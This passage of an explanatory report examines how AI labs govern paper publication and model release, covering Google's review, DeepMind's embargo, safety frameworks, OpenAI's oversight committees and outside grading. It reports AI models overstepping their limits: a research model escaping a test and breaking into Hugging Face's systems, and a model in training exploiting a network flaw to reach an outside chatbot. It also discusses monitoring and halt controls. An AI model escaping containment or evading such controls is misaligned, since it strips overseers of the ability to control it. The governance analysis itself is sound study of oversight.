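The wording of the right also matters, because the U.S. Code defines the owner of a trade secret as anyone with rightful title to it or a licence in it. A researcher with a licence to publish the weights could argue that she is an owner and can't misappropriate her own secret, even if she ignores a condition of the licence. The lab would reduce this risk by giving her a limited permission and stating that it grants no licence or ownership.

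A lab could permit release only through a set procedure. Staff would keep their full duty of secrecy, except that a named employee could publish a model 30 days after giving the board written notice. If she uploaded the weights on the third day, the lab could still sue her and anyone who knowingly received them from her. If she waited the full 30 days, it could not sue, so the board would have to use that time to persuade her not to publish or, if her contract allowed it, to change the rule.

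## How research labs decide what staff may publish

Most researchers at an AI company first encounter its release rules when they want to publish a paper. The paper has to pass *publication review*, in which managers, and often lawyers, read the draft and can ask for changes or refuse it. Most universities have given up this power over their professors' papers. A company can use review to keep a dangerous finding from spreading, but also to hold back findings that would embarrass it or help a competitor.

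### How a paper got through review at Google in 2020

In December 2020 the Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin described Google's procedure, drawing on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews with staff. Google already had a standard review that checked papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Around June 2020 it added a second review for "sensitive topics", and asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on such a topic.

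The topics included face analysis, sentiment analysis, and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. There were dozens of others, including the oil industry, China, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and any study of bias in Google's own services. Dave and Dastin don't print the whole list, but none of their examples is a weapon or a hacking technique. According to an internal page, even projects that seem inoffensive increasingly raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

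Managers could also step in. Shortly before a study of recommendation software came out, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products, including YouTube. Their draft had warned that such systems can promote disinformation and lead to political polarisation. The published paper instead says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and doesn't credit the Google researchers who worked on it.

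An author who objected had to argue with the reviewers, and the two sides exchanged more than 100 emails over one paper. Dave and Dastin mention no separate body that could overrule a refusal.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, arguing among other things that the models could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google ordered her not to publish it. Gebru says the company fired her after she questioned the order, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought its date forward.

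Jeff Dean, the senior vice president responsible for research, said the paper dwelt on potential harms and ignored current efforts to address them. He also told staff that the authors had submitted the draft a day before their deadline, when the review needed two weeks. As one of her conditions for staying, Gebru had asked Google to tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, but Google refused.

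An academic referee might well have raised Dean's first objection, and academic referees are usually anonymous too. But if one journal rejects a paper, its author can send it to another. Gebru's reviewers worked for her employer, and their refusal applied wherever she might submit the paper. Mitchell told Reuters that if Google stopped papers for reasons that had nothing to do with high-quality peer review, "then we're getting into a serious problem of censorship".

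The paper appeared at an academic conference in March 2021 despite Google's order. Some of its authors worked elsewhere, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. A company's publication review binds only its own staff, so a finding shared with outsiders is about as hard to withhold as a jointly built model. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review. Dean acknowledged that too many checks can become cumbersome and promised to improve the process.

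### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had a reputation for publishing important work. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the laboratory now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

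If a paper needs three approvals, and each reviewer independently approves 80% of sound papers, only about half of sound papers will be approved on the first attempt. Authors can revise and resubmit, so some papers are only delayed, but a researcher who expects a long dispute may not write the paper.

Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made its Gemini model look bad. A current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research outside the company.

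Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web in *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. The embargo, as the newspaper described it, applied to generative AI, so it might not have covered a protein model. The need to win over several colleagues could still have delayed its release.

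In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been chief technology officer. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. That promise concerns DeepMind's independence within Google and does not settle how much freedom its researchers have.

In November it emerged that many staff at DeepMind's London laboratory had also signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, as a condition of employment. Wilkins (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of them joined an internal discussion about it. One employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. Google replied that it doesn't hold people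 to the clause after they leave and that new staff now sign different terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Publication review covers only the work a researcher submits, but a clause like this can also discourage her from telling the public that a reviewer has stopped a paper.

### Meta's FAIR laboratory

Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, started out more open. AI pioneer Yann LeCun co-founded it in 2013. Its researchers developed the image model Dino and PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI models, and Meta's Llama models also originated there. According to heise's *FAIR*, all of these are freely available, at least in part.

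In October 2025 The Information reported that FAIR's work now needed additional review before publication. Six people familiar with the matter said that FAIR staff saw this as a new limit on their freedom. Meta had been pressing FAIR to contribute more to its products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. LeCun told colleagues that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist.

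A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing. The denial and the report can both be true, because an extra review can slow papers down or discourage people from submitting them without blocking any. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, LeCun's discontent was also a reaction to Meta's choice of another scientist, Shengjia Zhao, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group. He left Meta at the end of 2025.

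Meta's policy on weights then changed direction twice within a year. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier open-source strategy. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, and said it planned to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended the plan in a 6,500-word essay on American competition with China. Reviewers of individual papers don't set company strategy, so a laboratory can tighten its rules on papers while its parent company publishes more weights.

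### What newer laboratories promise

LeCun now has his own company, AMI Labs, which develops models of the physical world. AMI Labs says on its website that it wants to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". In June 2026 LeCun criticised the US government for restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

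Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's decision on Gebru's paper, left in August 2026 to start a company, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) cites an interview in which he suggested the new company might make decisions not purely in its financial interest. He had less freedom to do that at Google because it is a public company.

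These statements describe only what the company intends to do and give its employees no rights. AMI Labs doesn't say who approves a paper or a model, or what a researcher can do if her managers decide not to release one. As a young company that depends on investors, it may also face the commercial pressure that changed FAIR.

No policy that journalists have described at Google, DeepMind or Meta lets an individual researcher release a model without approval, and AMI Labs doesn't publicly offer this right either. Companies rarely publish their contracts, so another developer may have one that allows it. The closest arrangement is probably Stanford's rule that inventors may put their inventions in the public domain if all co-inventors agree.

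### What the reviewers were protecting

Supporters of publication review often say it guards against misuse. The papers that journalists have covered give some idea of whether companies used it that way.

| Research | What review led to | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google study of recommendation software, 2020 | Authors removed Google products and softened the warnings | Reputation |
| Google study of language understanding, 2020 | Authors toned down a reference to Google Translate's mistakes | Reputation |
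| Google study of models that repeat their training data, 2020 | Authors removed a discussion of legal risks | Legal liability |
| Gebru's paper, 2020 | Google ordered her not to publish | Quality, according to Google; suppression, according to Gebru |
| DeepMind's "strategic" papers, reported in 2025 | A six-month wait | Competition |

The company did not say in any of these cases that someone might use the paper to cause harm. In the third case, the researchers had found that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A malicious reader could try to extract private information in the same way. But the passages removed before publication were about how such disclosures might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, which mattered mainly to Google.

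DeepMind's six-month embargo also fits a commercial purpose better than a safety one. Information security researchers who find a flaw commonly keep it quiet until the people responsible have had a chance to fix it, and how long that takes depends on the flaw. A standard wait gives a company time to use an idea before its competitors can, but it ends after six months whether or not anyone has dealt with the danger.

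The evidence has a strong bias, though. Researchers who think their employer suppressed a paper for commercial gain have a reason to call a journalist. Researchers whose employer blocked a paper because it described a new way to attack a power grid have much less reason to do so, and might agree with the decision. A laboratory could have blocked many dangerous papers without any of them becoming news. The cases prove that companies have used review to protect themselves, but we can't infer from them how often it has protected anyone else.

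A company that mixes commercial and safety review makes it harder to withhold dangerous research. Researchers who have seen reviewers call a paper sensitive because it mentions YouTube have less reason to believe them when a later paper describes a weapon. A laboratory could have separate people decide on commercial and on safety grounds, and require anyone who blocks a paper for safety to name the hazard in writing and say what would end the delay. Someone outside the author's chain of management could then hear an appeal. The company could still block papers to protect its secrets, but it would have to say openly that this was the reason.

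### What laboratories lose by restricting papers

Outsiders can check a result only if they can read how the researchers got it. This matters most for findings about a company's own products, because the company has the best access to the evidence and the strongest interest in a favourable answer. Dave and Dastin point out that authorities considering rules for AI have cited studies of bias and privacy. If companies soften such studies, regulators learn less about the models they are supposed to regulate, including whether a company should have withheld one.

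Restrictions may also drive researchers away. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks people in research and advanced engineering jobs. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

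Departures from DeepMind in those years may also have had other causes. Current and former staff mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, and low morale. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, both of which generally keep the weights of their best models closed. A wish to release models freely can't explain those moves, though some people may have hoped for more freedom to publish papers or choose their research.

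Withholding a paper is also less effective when staff leave. A departing researcher is not allowed to use her old employer's secrets, but she keeps a sense of which approaches are worth trying, which is hard to separate from ordinary skill. If strict publication rules prompt researchers to leave, they can keep a method out of a journal for six months and still help it reach a competitor.

### Why text, code and weights need different reviews

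*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes three kinds of hazard that research can create. An *attention hazard* points people towards a harmful idea, for example that criminals could use a cloned voice to trick someone's relatives. A *data hazard* provides detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that someone with technical skill can build on. A *product hazard* is finished software that anybody can use.

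Papers mostly create the first kind, and sometimes the second. Code and weights create the second, and the third once somebody packages them in an app. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for altering a person's facial expressions in a video in real time, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product. Ovadya and Whittlestone think this made harmful use much less likely. Synthetic photographs of faces, by contrast, became available to everyone once websites started generating them at a click. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this widening of access an *access ratchet* because it generally can't be undone.

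If a researcher writes a paper about a model that finds flaws in software, her manager can read it in an afternoon and ask her to delete the page that explains how she got the best results. No one can edit the model's weights this way, because its ability is spread over billions of numbers. A reviewer can judge that ability only by testing what the model does, including after someone has retrained it to remove its safeguards. A lawyer or press officer can review the paper, but reviewing the weights requires people who know how to attack computer networks.

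Approving a paper should never count as approving the model. Training code falls between the two. The more complete the published paper and code are, the less protection a lab gains by withholding the weights.

Even careful reviewers will miss some dangers. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe two pieces of research that each look innocent but enable serious misuse when someone combines them. Research may also advance in such small steps that no single paper is clearly the dangerous one. Both problems are reasons to have a central reviewer, who sees many projects, rather than let each author decide. But one laboratory's reviewer can't see or stop what other laboratories publish, which limited OpenAI when it tried to withhold a language model in 2019.

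### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs of text. It released a small version with 124 million parameters but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code. OpenAI said people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam.

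OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, the company and outside partners studied how people might misuse the model and whether software could detect its output. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size. OpenAI still controlled its own weights, but its paper had explained GPT-2's design and how the training text was collected from web pages, so the graduates could build a similar collection and train on it. Withholding the details of the method as well would have gained OpenAI more time but made its results harder to check.

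Some researchers complained at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and that they couldn't examine its claims without the model. The lack of visible misuse seems to support them, but it would also be expected if the delay had worked. Language models far more capable than GPT-2 are now freely available, so the harm it could have done looks small in retrospect. OpenAI didn't know that in February 2019, and because it released the model in steps, it could have stopped at 355 million parameters if the first versions had caused trouble.

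### When the finding itself is the danger

Seven years later OpenAI withheld the method too. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to their models, including internal ones, to keep them from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

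Anthropic had behaved differently in July, when its researchers used a Claude model to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. These were HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, weakened by using fewer rounds of scrambling. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks in detail and explains that neither affected any system in use. The December weaknesses are in mathematics that people rely on today, so publishing the details could have helped attackers before defenders had changed their systems.

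The statement explains the delay and how it could end. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They support the government's call to move to newer standards, which use different mathematics and don't share the flaws. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The newer standards are public, so others can switch without learning how the attack works.

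Withholding the methods also benefits the companies, which keep a valuable capability to themselves. Outsiders can't yet check how serious the weaknesses are or whether the companies are withholding more than they need to. The joint statement doesn't give a date for publishing the methods or name an independent body to decide on publication. On the evidence so far, though, safety explains this decision much better than it explains DeepMind's embargo, because the companies disclosed that the problem exists and told people what to do about it.

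The announcement is itself an attention hazard, because every well-equipped laboratory can learn from it that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them. Two companies made their discoveries separately, so a third could do the same, and the statement says that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The companies evidently thought it more important to prompt defenders to act.

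Labs also have to rely on the people who know about an attack. Model weights are a large file, and a company can restrict who copies them, but a researcher may be able to remember the main idea of an attack and write it down at home. Suppose each of these people has a 1% chance of disclosing it before most of the internet has changed over, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one discloses it is about 10% with ten people and 39% with fifty.

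## Who signs off a release at the largest developers

Most large developers have a *safety framework* for model releases, a set of published rules on testing and safeguarding their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and concluded that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

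### Who recommends, who decides and who only hears about it

If a developer only has to inform its board before a release, a board member can object, but the release goes ahead unless someone with the authority to stop it agrees with her. A duty to inform the board is therefore much weaker than a board veto, and the table below lists the two separately.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety, the first five companies in the table above had all published or updated fuller frameworks by mid-2026, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The rows for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 rules, so some details may have changed since.

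| Developer | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule or block | Must only be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No one named | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model | Internal councils, once a model reaches a warning level | Unclear | Not specified |
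| Meta | Experts from several fields | A leadership team | No one named | Not specified |
| xAI | Staff responsible for each type of risk | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai | No published rules as of June 2026 | – | – | – |

The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI that connects a dangerous test result to a release decision. A model could therefore cross one of xAI's own danger thresholds without anyone having a duty to stop its release.

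Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, had neither a published framework nor a clear governance structure when the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. The same was true of two other Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Z.ai has since co-written the risk framework that describes its staged release of GLM-5.3. The order of those stages does not establish who approves each one, especially the last, when the company publishes the weights.

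### OpenAI's advisers and executives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

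At OpenAI, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads both reports. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then judges how much risk remains and recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates, so below the board, one person makes the decision.

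The advisers can't release a model or stop a release. If they recommend against a model and the chief executive disagrees, the model goes out unless the board steps in. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override them. That would give the advisers a veto, which, like any veto, would stop some beneficial releases as well as harmful ones. The veto would have less effect than if the advisers judged independently, because they are company leaders and see the same test results as the chief executive.

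OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so an adviser who has opposed a release may need the chief executive's approval to stay on. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under the group and that the rotation was meant to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives".

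In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This did not change anyone's formal authority. But advisers depend on the evidence they receive, and a team whose main job is launching products may look less hard for reasons to delay.

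A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers severe risks, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved", but the document does not specify by whom and refers readers to the older framework for such details. When it announced the new document in May, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

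The newer document requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. This makes it harder to approve a release casually and gives later investigators a written justification to check. California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework doesn't say who must approve a release, the developer is unlikely to violate it by letting the wrong person approve one.

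The power to change the rules also matters, since executives who can't get a model through the process could try to loosen it. At OpenAI, the safety advisers, several department heads and the executives can propose changes to the newer framework, and the legal department manages the process. The company presents major changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The document doesn't require either body to approve a change before it takes effect.

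### The committee that can block a release

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee consists of members of the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until any safety concerns are resolved.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It had four members in late 2025, according to the Associated Press. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, so he no longer had a vote on whether it should overrule him.

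The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return. In the coalition's view, the most important is that when the new company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Directors of an ordinary company could also weigh the revenue lost to a delay.

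California's agreement also names Kolter, who sits on the non-profit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see all its safety information. This access addresses a common weakness of outside directors, who often learn only what executives choose to tell them.

Accounts differ on how much power the committee has. The Associated Press wrote that it can halt the release of any model it considers unsafe. Kolter said that the agreements confirm its authority to delay or block releases, but also that "we can request delays" until OpenAI meets certain conditions. That wording suggests a weaker power, since an executive can decline a request. Сизов (2026), retelling a TechCrunch report in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, wrote that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. The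 agreements and the board's power over OpenAI's executives make the stronger reading more plausible.

Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used this power. If it hasn't, the veto may be working well because executives hold back models they expect the committee to reject, or the committee may be approving everything. Outsiders can't tell which from its silence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter but thought the commitments could be only words on paper.

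On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put Astra on the market within about a week, the first release of a model at the Critical level. The company described the stronger safeguards it had added, but Kolter had made no public comment on its recent security incidents, and the committee's reasons for allowing the release remain unknown.

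Paul Christiano joined the committee that month. He had helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback while at OpenAI, and after leaving in 2021 he founded a research centre on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of rapidly accelerating AI leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stresses that these figures are subjective. He also doubts that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

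His appointment gives the committee a member who understands the technology and is willing to say publicly that it is dangerous. But if the committee decides by majority, he can't block a release without persuading other members. He writes that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all developers by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. The committee's veto is hard to judge by that standard.

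A veto's effect also depends on how many releases reach the committee in time. Suppose commercial pressure leads executives to approve a harmful release half the time, while the committee would wrongly allow it 16% of the time. If the committee reviews every release, 8% of harmful releases go ahead. If it hears of only half of all releases before launch, 29% of harmful ones do.

### OpenAI's three stages

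OpenAI added reviews at earlier points after one of its research models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, an argument, backed by evidence, about how risky the model is. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings surprises,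 and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in isolated computer systems without internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for ordinary work outside those systems. In external deployment, OpenAI offers it to customers. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both its behaviour and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language account, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

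The review before internal deployment would have stopped the manager in the invented lab from opening a model to all staff on his own authority. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so a mistake could do damage long before any public launch. Staff first test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work to see how it behaves.

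The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. As 日本時事新聞 describes the arrangement, neither has to approve every step. This is understandable for small updates, because a committee of part-time directors can't examine them all. But whoever decides which models are important enough to send to the advisers can determine whether the stronger reviewers ever see a model.

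OpenAI also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but giving the order can take much longer. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A faster switch would have saved little of that time. A clear rule that lets whoever is on duty stop the job first and explain later would help more, because a pause in training is easy to reverse.

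Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish a report of an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This prevents a single employee from publishing the details of an attack that others might copy.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, together decided whether a model's tests and safeguards were good enough to go ahead. If both had to agree, the officer had a veto, which OpenAI's advisers lack. But the officer worked under the chief executive, who could presumably appoint someone else.

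Few companies have such an officer. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% on this criterion. They gave G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The median score of the twelve companies was zero.

Anthropic had to tell its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust about the decision, and the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees could elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The company also had to notify them of actions that could significantly change its business.

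The trustees could not approve or block a particular model. To stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the board would then have to give him an order or dismiss him. Launching a hosted model takes hours, so the trust would usually be too late to prevent a launch. It has more influence over what sort of people run the company in the long term, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

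OpenAI's committee has more direct power over a single release than Anthropic's trust does, but the trust's members are more independent, in that they do not also direct the company. Neither arrangement lets an ordinary employee release or block a model.

In 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. The Future of Life Institute criticised the new version for retreating from earlier commitments to pause, and recommended that the company restore them. If the rules no longer require a pause at a certain level of danger, the officer who signs off releases can follow them exactly and still approve the model.

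### When a release went around the reviewers

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the new Bing contained an early version of GPT-4, which had not yet been released, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval.

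Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. OpenAI replied to the newspaper only in general terms, saying it was proud of its record of providing safe and capable systems.

Microsoft's tests were small, and no one has shown that they hurt anybody. But they show how a review can fail when two organisations have copies of the same model, even if both have agreed to the review. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. The directors could have dismissed the chief executive at any time, but they had not known about a release that their rules were supposed to cover.

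A second dispute was over whether the joint board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need that review. When Murati asked OpenAI's top lawyer, he did not recall giving that advice. A new model clearly needs review, but a faster version of an approved one might not, so a developer under pressure has a reason to describe a model as an update.

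Later that month the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal. The firm attributed it to a breakdown of trust.

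Both could be right, since directors can lose trust in an executive over what he tells them about safety even if no product is unsafe. The board tried to remove a chief executive, not delay a model, so the episode is a poor test of a release veto. But it gives a reason to doubt that directors can use their most drastic power against a popular executive. A committee's power to delay a single model is more limited and may be easier to use.

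These disputes are also a reason to record approvals where a reviewer can see them. If a release system blocks a model's launch until the joint board enters its approval, nobody needs to rely on an executive's memory of a lawyer's advice. A company could also have someone outside the product team decide what counts as a new model.

### How outside assessors grade decision authority

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Governance covers who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audits, board oversight, safety culture and openness. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median score was 18% overall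 and 20% for governance.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion. For governance that score was 75%, which is 55 points above the median and the widest gap of the four groups. For analysing risk it was only 39%, as nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well. Companies do know how to appoint a risk officer or write down who has a veto, and at least one of them has done much of this. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which would check whether executives had followed the rules.

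The study measures what companies promise, so a developer can score well while ignoring its rules, or score badly despite strict private ones. Even a poor promise earns credit. The scores are most useful for finding gaps that a company could fill immediately.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and looks beyond their frameworks. Seven experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

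| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |

Three of the four indicators in the last column concern whistleblowing, meaning how well a company treats employees who report a danger, and the fourth covers whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The power to approve or halt a release falls mostly under "safety frameworks", where it is only part of one of four indicators, so a company could raise its grade in either column considerably without giving anyone a veto over releases.

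The two assessments also overlap, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the grading. Both assessments found that decision authority is unclear, but this is weaker evidence than the same finding from two separate investigations. The institute could not verify what companies told it.

Both sources identify a weakness that no internal veto can fix. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a dangerous limit, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to their rivals could lower their standards together. The developer that most underestimates a danger then sets the standard for the rest, which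 recreates the unilateralist's curse between companies.

### When the government joins the decision

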